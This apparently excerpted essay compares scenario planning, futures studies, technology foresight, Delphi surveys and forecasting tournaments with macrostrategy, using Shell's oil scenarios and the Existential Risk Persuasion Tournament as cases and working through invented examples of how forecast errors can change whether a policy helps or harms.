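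Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, gives a candid account of trying scenarios at the French arm of the oil group Royal Dutch/Shell, where he worked. Since 1965 Shell had used a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed a familiar world. That assumption was doubtful in France for two reasons. Natural gas was the only fuel that could compete with oil there, and nobody knew how much would be available. The French government also favoured national oil companies, which held down Shell's market share, but the European Community might force France to open the market.

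Wack and his colleagues combined the two uncertainties to get four scenarios. The entries below are a simple reading of what each combination would have meant for Shell.

| | Little natural gas | Plenty of natural gas |
|---|---|---|
| **Oil rules stay the same** | Little competition from gas, but a limited share of the oil market | Strong competition from gas and a limited share of the oil market |
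| **France opens its oil market** | Little competition from gas and room to expand | Strong competition from gas, but room to expand |

Many planners still build scenarios by listing the forces driving change, picking two that are both important and uncertain, and crossing them to produce four scenarios. This failed at Shell because the four scenarios suggested obvious but conflicting strategies, and managers had no way to choose between them. The four scenarios that Shell's planners prepared for the whole group in 1971 had the same defect.

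The planners made progress when they began to separate what was uncertain from what was "predetermined", meaning events that had already happened but whose consequences had not yet unfolded. Wack wrote that if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, floods will reach the foot of the Himalayas within two days and Benares several days later.

In the oil market, the position of the exporting countries was the equivalent of the rain. Oil companies expected Saudi Arabia to pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985. But the Saudi government could not usefully spend that much revenue, and oil in the ground would hold its value better than cash in a bank. Indonesia had a large population and needed a great deal of money, but it lacked Saudi Arabia's reserves. Wack's team concluded that no exporter had both ample reserves and ample use for the revenue. The importing countries were about to need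 much more oil each year, so supply would fall short of demand and prices would rise.

In September 1972 the planners showed Shell's directors two families of scenarios. In the first, oil ran short around 1975, and the scenarios differed in who dealt with the shortage: private companies, governments or nobody. In the second, there was enough oil. The planners included this family mainly to discredit it. One of its scenarios required three very unlikely conditions: huge discoveries in every oil region, exporters willing to run down their reserves for money they could not spend, and no war or accident that called for spare capacity. Shell's own exploration staff put the chance of sufficient discoveries at 30 per cent in each region. Even with only three regions, and assuming discoveries in each were independent, the chance of sufficient discoveries in all of them would be 2.7 per cent.

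The directors decided to extend scenario planning to the central offices and larger operating companies and to warn the governments of oil-importing countries, but at most a third of Shell's important decision centres acted on the scenarios. So in 1973 the planners made the disruption their baseline. They told refiners and marketers that oil was about to become a low-growth industry, and added two "phantom" scenarios to estimate how much Shell would regret its preparations if the crisis came five or fifteen years late. They also argued that a price shock would affect countries so differently that no single strategy would suit them all, so Shell gave its national companies more freedom to make their own decisions. The oil embargo came that October, and Wack credits this decentralisation with helping Shell adjust faster.

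He was describing his own success, and other evidence is less flattering. Kleiner agrees in his profile that the energy scenarios helped Shell prosper more than its rivals. But he adds that Shell ignored many later warnings, made some extremely costly investments in the 1970s and 1980s, and caused a public relations disaster in 1995 with its plan to sink the Brent Spar oil storage facility in the North Sea. Kleiner also admits that he failed to interest his own clients in an unwelcome scenario. During the dot-com boom he helped an internet company prepare four scenarios, but the clients ignored "Gruel", in which investors stopped funding companies like theirs. Investors did stop, and the company did not survive.

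Recent work shows the same gap between having scenarios and using them. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, summarises a study of climate scenarios at 24 large Australian companies. Most gave little detail about how they had built their scenarios, and only some could point to a real change in investment, business model or risk management. Another study followed NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a planning team in the mid-2000s devised three scenarios that took commercial spaceflight into account. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic and rejected the scenarios at a retreat in 2006, but they gradually adopted the idea that the centre could link NASA with private and foreign partners.

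Governments use similar methods. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published its *Strategic Foresight Toolkit for Resilient Public Policy* in 2025. The toolkit describes possible disruptions that officials can use to question their assumptions, build scenarios and test their plans.

### Looking beneath the scenarios

Wack came to think his real task was to change how managers pictured the world. Sohail Inayatullah's causal layered analysis is a method for examining such pictures directly. The analyst starts with the "litany", the problem as it appears in headlines and official statistics, and then looks for its social and economic causes. The next layer is the worldview that makes those causes seem natural, and the deepest is a myth or metaphor that people seldom put into words. The analyst then works back up through the layers with a different metaphor to see what other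 futures it suggests.

Wahi's *The Common Futures of India and Pakistan* (2013) applies the method to two countries that have fought several wars. Wahi traces their rivalry to myths of suspicion and hatred, and proposes replacing these with the idea that each side could try treating the other as a friend. As a new metaphor, he suggests *Aman ki Asha* ("hope for peace"), the name of a campaign that newspaper groups in the two countries launched in 2010. He then describes a future in which India and Pakistan act together on poverty and climate change.

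This resembles the search for crucial considerations, since both involve looking for a hidden assumption that would overturn a plan. But Wahi has no way to compare his new metaphor with others or to estimate how likely anyone is to adopt it. The renewed fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 does not refute him, because he never predicted peace, but it illustrates how hard it is to prove such an analysis wrong.

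### Dator and Bell on prediction

Jim Dator, who taught futures studies at the University of Hawaii for decades, stated the field's standard position that "the future" cannot be predicted because it does not exist. In *What Futures Studies Is, and Is Not* (1995), he argues that futurists should study people's images of the future, since people act on them. He says futurists can also forecast several alternative futures and help groups imagine, pursue and keep revising the ones they prefer. In his view, the future that experts consider most likely is often one of the least likely to happen.

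*A primer on Futures Studies, foresight and the use of scenarios* (Voros, 2001) makes a similar point with three premises adapted from Amara. The premises are that the future is not predetermined, that nobody could predict it even if it were, because nobody could measure the present precisely enough, and that people's choices influence it.

In *Foundations of Futures Studies*, the Yale sociologist Wendell Bell defended "prediction" as a name for any statement about how the future might turn out. Peter Bishop, who reviewed the book in Actuarial Futures (1998), called this position highly unusual. Bell accepted that predictions may be multiple, conditional and uncertain, and hoped to persuade other forecasters to see theirs the same way. Bishop thought the effort futile and feared that futurists would lose the distinction that set them apart from economists and demographers.

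Bell kept the word because he thought futurists should be open to refutation. In *Creativity, Skepticism, and Visioning the Future*, Bell (2005) urged his colleagues to seriously try to falsify one another's claims and to provisionally accept those that survived. He argued that because futurists want people to act on their visions, they have a special duty not to encourage "futile or harmful" action. *Prediction, Explanation and the Epistemology of Future Studies* defends prediction on related grounds, treating an argument for a prediction as evidence in its favour rather than proof that it must come true.

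Bostrom is closer to Bell than to Dator. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom 2009) criticises two scholars of science policy, Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, for calling predictability irrelevant to preparing for the future. They recommended learning from experience, paying attention to the present and building resilient institutions. Bostrom replies that each of these relies on prediction. Experience is useful only if its lessons will still apply, and someone has to work out which institutions will prove resilient. He wants better conditional predictions, which state what will happen if someone takes a given action. He also counts being able to rule out even one scenario as a degree of predictability.

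By that standard Wack was predicting too, although a 2013 history of Shell's scenarios in the Harvard Business Review says the scenarios were never really about predicting the future. His team ruled out the three miracles, and by 1973 they were certain that oil prices would rise, though they did not know when or by how much. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is the same kind of prediction, since it has no date either.

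Futurists declined to make point predictions decades before FHI opened, and with more conviction than Bostrom, so this cannot be what distinguishes macrostrategy from futures studies. In *Forecasting*, Amara and Salancik had already distinguished their work from scientific prediction by its purpose, since a futurist wants a model good enough to support choices rather than one to test.

Futurists also care whether a policy helps or harms. During the petrol shortage of 1973, Hawaii's governor asked people to give up inessential driving and use their cars only to get to work. According to Bell (2013), in *James A. Dator: The Man Who Beats the Drum for Futures Studies*, Dator wanted the governor to forbid driving to work instead, since many people could work at home but nobody could surf there. He was partly joking, but his argument reversed the conclusion about a policy by questioning an assumption,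 much as a crucial consideration does.

### Whose future, by what measure, and how far ahead

The two fields differ more in how they treat values. Dator sees the main task of futures studies as helping individuals and groups work out what future they prefer. Voros regards preferable futures as value judgements that vary widely between people. The futurist may challenge a group's preferences but leaves the group to decide, whereas FHI's researchers chose the goal themselves. If a city's residents preferred a future that slightly raised the risk of human extinction, a macrostrategist would still count it as worse.

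This contrast has exceptions. Dator complained that all governments severely discount the needs of future generations, and asked his students to design governments that would not. Bell devoted the second volume of his *Foundations* to arguing that people can assess values objectively. Many futurists share FHI's concern for posterity, but few turn it into a single scale for ranking every scenario.

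Dator's four alternative futures show what difference such a scale makes. They are continued growth, collapse, discipline (in which a society restrains itself to serve some overriding aim) and transformation. In SOIF's interview *The prediction business*, he says he found that serious people already believed in these futures, and that he did not invent them. He regards all four as equally likely in the long run, and wants people who believe in one to get a feeling for the other three.

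Suppose growth is worth 100, collapse 0, discipline 60 and transformation 150. If all four are equally likely, the expected value is 77.5. If a strict law on new technology lowers the chances of collapse and of transformation from 25 to 20 per cent each, and raises the chance of discipline to 35 per cent, the expected value falls to 76, so the law does slight harm. But if transformation is worth only 100, the same law raises the expected value from 65 to 66, so it does slight good. A macrostrategist has to settle both the values and the shift in probabilities to tell whether the law does good or harm. A futurist using Dator's method would ask people to imagine living in each of the four futures and then reconsider what they want. This produces no verdict on the law, but it doesn't rely on numbers that nobody can check.

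Macrostrategy also usually looks further ahead than futures studies. Shell asked its companies to look 15 years ahead, and Bishop reports that futurists prefer to forecast more than ten years out. Macrostrategists consider humanity's whole future. Bostrom argues that distance does not always make prediction harder. For example, it may be difficult to guess where a traveller will be after one hour but easy to know that she will have arrived after five. Some futurists take an equally broad view, however. Voros describes a "civilisational foresight" that aims to change the direction of human society, and he considers it the most urgently needed and least common kind of foresight.

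### Technology foresight and the Delphi survey

Technology foresight is usually done for a government with a research budget. John Irvine and Ben Martin, science policy researchers at the University of Sussex, did much to shape the early practice with *Foresight in Science: Picking the Winners* (1984). They examined how governments and companies in several countries, including Japan, chose which research to support. Martin later defined foresight as a systematic attempt to look into the longer-term future of science, technology, the economy and society to identify the research likely to bring the greatest economic and social benefits.

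Japan's Science and Technology Agency carried out its first national foresight survey in 1971, and Japan has repeated it about every five years, typically looking some 30 years ahead. Britain announced a Technology Foresight Programme in a 1993 white paper, *Realising Our Potential*, and set up panels from business, universities and government for different sectors. Both countries used the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND had developed to collect expert opinion without letting the most senior or talkative person dominate.

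A Delphi survey runs roughly as follows:

1. The organisers write short statements about possible developments, such as the practical use of a certain kind of battery.
2. Experts say, anonymously, when they expect each development to happen. They usually also rate its importance, their own knowledge of the subject and the obstacles in the way.
3. The organisers send everybody a summary of the answers.
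4. The experts answer again, and may change their minds or explain why they still disagree.

Suppose seven experts give dates for the battery. In the first round they answer 2032, 2034, 2035, 2038, 2042, 2050 and "never". After seeing the summary they answer 2034, 2035, 2036, 2038, 2040, 2043 and "never". The middle answer is 2038 in both rounds, but the dates are closer together in the second. The experts may have learned from one another, or some may have disliked being far from the rest. Agreement alone does not show that 2038 is a good estimate. A middle date is also not a probability, so no one can score it the way the best forecasting contests score forecasts.

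A minister cannot decide what to fund from a list of expected dates alone, because a technology might arrive soon and still offer Britain little. The British panels combined the survey with their own discussions and wider consultation. The programme's steering group then compared areas of research by their attractiveness, meaning the economic and social benefits they might bring, and their feasibility, which included whether Britain had the scientific and industrial strength to exploit them. Areas that did well on both became priorities. The government expected its research councils to take the results into account, and ran a competition, the Foresight Challenge, to fund joint projects between universities and companies.

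Japan's surveys have run long enough for their early forecasts to be checked. Researchers at the country's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy, which took over the surveys, asked experts to judge whether each of the more than 600 topics in the first one had come about fully, partly or not at all. After about twenty years, roughly two-thirds had come about at least in part. This is a respectable result, but it depends heavily on the partial successes, and "partly" leaves room for generous judgement. It also does not show how close the forecasts came to the right dates, or whether Japan backed the right research. A government could have funded a technology that arrived on time and did no good, or helped bring about a success that it later counted as a correct forecast.

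### Which technologies to slow

Differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in a 2002 paper on existential risks, also involves ranking technologies. Foresight panels usually do no more than withhold support from the technologies they rank lowest, but Bostrom's approach also allows for technologies whose successful development would do more harm than good.

Imagine three areas of research with these invented scores out of ten:

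| Research area | Benefit to the country | Feasibility | Effect of faster progress on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered viruses for medicine | 9 | 8 | Raises it |
| Better solar cells | 7 | 8 | Little effect |
| Rapid detection of new diseases | 5 | 7 | Lowers it |

A foresight panel that multiplies the first two scores would rank the viruses first with 72, solar cells second with 56 and disease detection last with 35. Someone who cared only about existential risk would put detection first and try to slow development of the viruses, or at least delay it until detection improved. That person would treat the viruses' high feasibility score as a reason to develop safeguards quickly, rather than as a reason to invest in the viruses.

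It also matters whose benefit the panel considers. A government may back a dangerous technology because a rival is developing it, and count a lead over that rival as a national benefit. The same lead could be good or bad for humanity, as in the nanotechnology ladder, so the national and global standards need not conflict.

In practice, every foresight exercise affects the order in which technologies arrive, because money and researchers that go to one area are not available to another. The organisers of a Delphi survey could ask experts whether a technology should come later, or which safeguard should come before it. The experts would then be giving opinions on whether getting a technology sooner would be good or bad. They might be poorly placed to judge this, because the people who know most about a technology often work on it and have reasons to want it soon.

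### What physics permits

Expert surveys work best for developments that someone already sees how to achieve. For more distant technologies, Bostrom relies on a method that the engineer Eric Drexler called exploratory engineering, or theoretical applied science. It uses established physical laws and computer simulation to study systems that nobody can build yet. FHI took a close interest in the approach. According to Sandberg's history of the institute, Drexler, Bostrom and the physicist David Deutsch discussed at a May 2012 seminar how one might analyse the limits of technological progress.

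Space travel provides an early example. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for the speed a rocket can gain:

Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here vₑ is the exhaust speed, m₀ is the mass of the rocket with its fuel and m₁ is its mass without fuel. To reach orbit, a rocket needs a gain of about 9.4 kilometres per second, including what it loses to gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen can produce an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second. The fuelled rocket must therefore weigh about eight times as much as the empty one, which is difficult but possible, and easier if the rocket drops parts of itself on the way. A reader of Tsiolkovsky's work could conclude that chemical rockets might reach orbit, but could not have used the equation to predict that this would first happen in 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite.

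A Delphi panel would have produced a date, though possibly an inaccurate one. Exploratory engineering gives a firmer answer to the narrower question of whether an imagined technology is feasible. Bostrom calls it arguably the best method available for this purpose, though he concedes that it will not always give a definitive answer. Combined with his completion conjecture, it yields a kind of forecast about which capabilities people will eventually have.

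To put technologies in a better order, macrostrategists need to know roughly what order to expect and how far a given effort could change it. Experts' estimates of arrival dates could help with both. If a dangerous technology is ten years away and its safeguard is fifty, a little extra money for the safeguard will not make it arrive first. Macrostrategists who set dates aside and ask only whether hastening a technology would be good or bad may therefore still need dates to set priorities.

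### Work that belongs to both fields

The boundary is also unclear in published work. In 2019 the journal *Foresight* published *Long-term trajectories of human civilization*, by Seth Baum and thirteen co-authors, including Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong of FHI. They considered the whole period during which human civilisation could exist and sorted its possible courses into four groups: staying much as it is, suffering a catastrophe, changing radically through technology, and spreading beyond the Earth. They thought the first was unlikely to last into the distant future.

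The list resembles Dator's four futures and the four families of scenarios in Bostrom's 2009 essay (extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and a "posthuman" condition). All three sets include some kind of disaster and some kind of transformation. Dator wants people to take each future seriously before they choose one, whereas Bostrom discusses which of his scenarios are likely to endure.

Baum and his colleagues argue that some present actions may affect the course civilisation takes, which is almost exactly how Bostrom defines macrostrategy. But they do not choose a single standard for evaluating those actions. They conclude that whether anyone should take them depends on ethical as well as empirical questions, and that the actions matter more under some ethical views than others.

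## Forecasting and how much of it a sign requires

Forecasters estimate how probable particular events are and then compare their estimates with what happened. They ask what will happen more directly than anyone else, and they have much better evidence about their own accuracy than futurists or macrostrategists do. Judging whether an action helps or harms also requires probabilities, but the judgment depends on how much the action changes them.

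### From a question to a score

A forecaster needs a question that will have a clear answer. "Will the World Health Organization declare a new public health emergency of international concern during 2027?" works, because anyone can look up the answer on 1 January 2028. "Will there be another serious pandemic soon?" is too vague, because people could argue afterwards about what "serious" and "soon" meant.

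The forecaster next finds a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. The WHO made such declarations in 7 of the 16 years from 2009 to 2024, so 44 per cent is a reasonable starting estimate. If a dangerous strain of flu began to spread in March 2027, the forecaster might go up to 70 per cent, and would come down if the outbreak faded. Organisers can then pool several people's estimates, for example by taking the median. If five forecasters give 50, 60, 70, 75 and 90 per cent, the median is 70. Pooling usually helps because people's errors partly cancel out.

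Forecasters commonly measure accuracy with the Brier score. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, give it as

Brier score = 2 × (1 − f)²

where f is the probability that the forecaster gave to the correct answer. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. If the WHO declares an emergency, the forecast of 70 per cent scores 2 × 0.3², or 0.18. If it doesn't, f is 0.3 and the score is 0.98. Someone who says 50 per cent scores 0.5 either way. The rule rewards honesty: a person who really believes in a 70 per cent chance can expect a score of 0.42 from saying so, and a worse one, 0.60, from claiming to be certain.

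The Brier score is less useful for very unlikely disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1 per cent chance and another gives it 0.01 per cent. If it happens, they score 1.96 and 2.00, which are almost the same, although one thought the disaster a hundred times more likely. Karger and colleagues therefore prefer a logarithmic score, ln(f), for existential risks. The two forecasters would then score −4.6 and −9.2, and anyone who had called the disaster impossible would score minus infinity. No scoring rule can help if the disaster is human extinction and it happens, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

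### What the tournaments found

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying expert prediction in the 1980s. According to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Tetlock was struck that respected analysts disagreed so fundamentally about the course of the cold war. He asked experts for probabilities, waited to see what happened, and reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the average expert did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules.

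His later results were more encouraging. In 2010 the US government began a tournament in which research teams competed to find the best ways of collecting and combining forecasts of world events. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. They trained their forecasters, put them in teams, and adjusted and pooled their estimates. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) recounts that these forecasters were more accurate than professional intelligence analysts who could read classified information. Tetlock called those with the best records superforecasters.

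Forecasters now often do well on questions of this kind. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. Events happened about as often as the platforms' probabilities implied, although the forecasts had systematic errors in some highly consequential areas.

AI systems have also caught up with the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still did better than any single bot. A team of all 274 bots did far worse than the best ten, so pooling more forecasts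 does not help if the extra ones are poor.

These contests cover a short period. The spring 2026 round had 297 scored questions, and Metaculus chose events that would be settled between January and May of that year. Macrostrategists need to know whether people who do well on such questions also know anything about the next century.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, tried to find out in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and biology. They answered questions about risks up to the year 2100 and dozens more about nearer events. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion. Participants worked alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters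 and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read the reasoning of another team. The organisers paid people for accuracy and for explanations that improved others' forecasts.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay out, so they also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts. Karger and colleagues described this method, called reciprocal scoring, in their 2022 report. Two teams of good forecasters each guess the other's median answer. If the teams cannot collude, each team's best strategy should be to work out what a careful person would believe. The organisers can score the guesses within days.

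The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports the results. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| | Median chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Median chance of human extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Few participants changed their minds during four months of argument, even though they could earn money for persuading others. Those who predicted other participants' views well tended to give lower estimates of every risk.

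Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of an embarrassing correction. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. Participants who commented on the announcement offered more mundane reasons. One recalled a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where replies took more than a week.

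The levels themselves may also be unreliable. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and half of the experts dropped out before the end, so those who remained may not represent their fields. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the question used odds ("1 in …") than when it used percentages. Practised forecasters are probably less easily swayed by the format, but nobody has shown by how much.

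Even the ranking of the risks is uncertain. The superforecasters thought nuclear war about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction by 2100. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*, put the existential risk from engineered pandemics over the next century at about thirty times that from nuclear war. His estimates include permanent collapse as well as extinction, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

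By mid-2025 the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated AI, with superforecasters giving a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. They were too optimistic about green technology, expecting hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 or less per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

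Individuals in both groups failed to beat either of two very simple rules, predicting no change or extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat trend extension.

Short-run accuracy was unrelated to people's views on long-run risk, which is the most important result for macrostrategy. The most accurate quarter of participants were about as worried about 2100 as the least accurate quarter, so the scores give no reason to prefer either the 1 per cent or the 6 per cent estimate. The test was small, with thirty-eight questions over three years, and the next batch can be scored in 2030.

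### Accuracy beyond a few years

Outside this tournament, few people have checked forecasts over decades. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) summarises a study by Fye and colleagues that did this for technology forecasts. They counted a forecast as successful if its timing was off by at most 30 per cent of the predicted interval, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2010 could be up to six years early or late. By this measure, 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of those for eleven years or more did. Forecasts for more than twenty years ahead are so rare that one study dropped them as outliers.

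*How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by the large grantmaker Open Philanthropy, explains why it is hard to learn from the historical record. Past forecasters rarely gave probabilities and often had little incentive to be accurate, and there is usually no simple rule to compare their forecasts with. A low success rate could mean that the distant future is unpredictable, or only that the forecasters were not trying very hard.

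How well people can forecast, and how far ahead, also depends on the subject. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) notes that Tetlock and Gardner suggest a rough limit of five years for geopolitical forecasts, whereas Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years, was a good guide for nearly fifty years. It also points out that it is easier to say whether the United States will exist in ten years than whether a particular senator will be its president. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture and his claim that humanity will eventually either die out or reach technological maturity are broad predictions, so a forecaster's record on dated events such as elections neither supports nor refutes them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that people can be well calibrated on precise short-term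 questions and badly calibrated on vague long-term ones.

Stuart Armstrong of FHI added to this sceptical evidence. He and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and found that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had already failed. FHI also collected forecasts, including a 2008 survey of global catastrophic risks by Sandberg and Bostrom, which is included in its *Archived Papers*. The median participant at an Oxford conference put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19 per cent, three times the median among the experts in 2022. The 2008 survey was an informal poll of people who had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophe, and neither figure can be checked for many decades.

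### Whether planners can do without prediction

Planners who respond to this record by focusing on learning and adapting would still need prediction, as Bostrom argues in his reply to Crow and Sarewitz. He accepts that flexible plans and quick reactions are often sensible. But a society that only reacts could fall into a trap it needed to foresee, and an existential catastrophe would leave nobody to learn from it.

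He recognises weaker degrees of predictability than being able to rule out a scenario. It is easier to say that one possibility is more likely than another, and the weakest degree he describes is having some basis for criticising one set of probabilities as less reasonable than another. He thinks human knowledge of the far future lies somewhere between certainty and "absolutely no clue". This argument shows that every planner relies on some prediction, but not that anyone's predictions are good enough for a particular decision.

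A planner most needs conditional predictions of the form "if x is done, y will result", which Bostrom wanted to improve. A forecaster who says there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe has not told anyone what to do about it. To judge an action's sign, a planner has to compare two forecasts, one for the world in which someone takes the action and one for the world in which nobody does.

### Calculating a sign

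The sign of an action *a* is the sign of this sum over all the possible outcomes *o*:

Σ [P(*o* if *a* is done) − P(*o* if *a* is not done)] × V(*o*)

V(*o*) is the value of the outcome under the chosen evaluation standard. The action helps if the sum is positive and harms if it is negative. An outcome that is equally likely with or without the action adds nothing to the sum, however important it is. Someone deciding whether to slow down computer hardware doesn't need to know the chance of an asteroid strike, unless slower hardware would affect that chance or how well people coped with a strike. Dates matter only if they affect the probabilities or the values.

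To see how much the remaining probabilities matter, suppose that the only outcomes are catastrophe and survival, that all catastrophes are equally bad, and that risks add up. Slower hardware gives people more time to make AI safe, which cuts the risk from AI by a tenth, from 10 per cent to 9. It also delays AI systems that could help stop engineered pandemics, which raises that risk from 4 per cent to 4.4. These numbers are invented. The total risk falls by 0.6 percentage points, so slower hardware helps.

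Now suppose the forecast was wrong by a factor of two and the risk from AI is really 20 per cent. Slower hardware cuts that by a tenth, to 18 per cent. The total risk falls by 1.6 points, so slower hardware still helps, and the forecasting error doesn't change the sign of the effect.

Then someone points out that only careful countries would slow down, which would give a reckless country the lead in AI and add 1.5 points of risk.

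| Change in risk, in percentage points | AI risk starts at 10% | AI risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from AI, with more time to prepare | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Risk from engineered pandemics | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| **Total so far** | **−0.6 (helps)** | **−1.6 (helps)** |
| A reckless country takes the lead | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| **New total** | **+0.9 (harms)** | **−0.1 (helps)** |

The sign now depends on the level of the risk from AI. Before anyone mentioned the reckless country, slower hardware helped as long as that risk was above 4 per cent, which both forecasts were. Afterwards it helps only if the risk is above 19 per cent. (Adding the risks is a slight simplification, but combining them exactly, as independent risks, gives the same four verdicts.)

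When every consideration points the same way, nobody needs a forecast to know the sign. If slower hardware reduced both risks and had no other effect, for example, it would help at any level of risk. When considerations conflict, misestimating the level of risk can change the sign unless one side clearly outweighs the other. The closer the balance, the more accurate the forecasts have to be. Deliberation ladders consist of conflicting considerations, so macrostrategists are likely to be in this position often.

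*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of faster science for health and income against the danger that science will help people engineer pandemics, using estimates of that danger from the 2022 tournament. Faster science is clearly good if one ignores the possibility that a pandemic could end civilisation. Once that possibility is included, whether it is good depends on how much one values the distant future and on whether one believes the experts or the superforecasters.

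The paper favours the superforecasters, partly because they were better at predicting other people's forecasts and partly because the experts may be biased towards pessimism. As a rough check, it adds up the chances of biological attack that different groups gave for a recent period. The upper range implied 5.4 attacks, and apparently there was one. This is some evidence that the more pessimistic forecasters overestimated the risk of attacks, but one attack in a few years is little evidence about the chance that an attack will end civilisation. Later scoring of the tournament didn't settle which group to believe either. So forecasters disagree about the level of a risk, and the sign of a policy as broad as funding science depends on who is right.

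### Forecasting the effects of actions

Forecasters can try to estimate the formula's two probabilities directly, by asking what will happen if someone acts and what will happen otherwise. The economist Robin Hanson, a research associate of FHI, proposed doing this with decision markets. Voters and their representatives would set the formula's values by defining success, and speculators would supply the probabilities by betting on which policies would achieve it.

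Suppose a government is considering a law on laboratory safety. The organisers open two markets in a contract that pays £100 if a laboratory leak causes an epidemic within ten years. Trades in the "law" market count only if the government passes the law, and trades in the "no law" market count only if it doesn't. The organisers refund the trades that don't count. If the contract costs £9 in the first market and £12 in the second, traders apparently expect the law to cut the risk from 12 per cent to 9.

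The trouble is that a government does not pass laws at random. Imagine that officials have a fair idea of how dangerous the laboratories are and traders do not:

| | Chance that this is the situation | Chance that the government passes the law | Risk without the law | Risk with the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous laboratories | 50% | 80% | 20% | 15% |
| Fairly safe laboratories | 50% | 20% | 4% | 3% |

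The law reduces the risk in both situations, on average from 12 per cent to 9. But if the government passes it, traders can infer that there is an 80 per cent chance that the laboratories are dangerous. They will pay (0.8 × 15) + (0.2 × 3), or £12.60, in the "law" market. If the government does not pass it, the laboratories are probably safe, and the price is (0.2 × 20) + (0.8 × 4), or £7.20. The prices are correct as conditional forecasts, but a government that took the difference between them as the law's effect would get the sign wrong and conclude that the law increased the risk by 5.4 percentage points.

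One remedy is for the government to decide by lottery on a few occasions and for the organisers to refund all trades on the others. Traders could then learn nothing about the laboratories from the decision, so the prices would be £9 and £12. This could work for small policy decisions that a government makes repeatedly. But few people would accept a lottery on whether to permit a technology that might end civilisation, and traders who bet that it would could not collect their winnings if they were right.

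Karger and colleagues suggested another approach in their 2022 report, which FHI published. (They were not on FHI's staff and had outside funding, but they thanked participants in its seminars for feedback.) They would ask forecasters to imagine that a policy took effect immediately, with everything else unchanged. This removes the question of when a government would act. A carbon tax could look useless simply because forecasters expect politicians to adopt it only after Florida is under water. The policy's benefit is then

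P(disaster without the policy) − P(disaster with the policy)

which is the formula for a sign with a single outcome. Dividing the benefit by the policy's cost gives a measure of leverage. In their example, $1 million buys a 1 per cent reduction in risk, $100 million buys 2 per cent and $1 billion buys 5 per cent. The cheapest policy does the most good per dollar, but a government with $100 million to spend on one policy should choose the one that costs $100 million.

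Forecasters who work this way do much of what Bostrom asks of macrostrategists, so questions about what helps, what harms and what to prioritize are not unique to macrostrategy. The answers are hard to check because only one of the two worlds being compared ever exists, so nobody can score the difference between them. Karger and colleagues instead use reciprocal scoring, which rewards each team for predicting the other's forecasts, but they acknowledge that two teams may agree because they share a misconception.

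They also want forecasters to look for early events that would change their minds about a distant risk. The best questions concern events that are informative and reasonably likely. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the chance of a wider nuclear war but is extremely improbable, whereas small naval clashes are much more likely but would hardly change the estimate. Such warning signs differ from Bostrom's signposts, which have to be worth changing as well as watching. More hospital visits may warn of an epidemic, but a government that turned patients away would not make the epidemic smaller.

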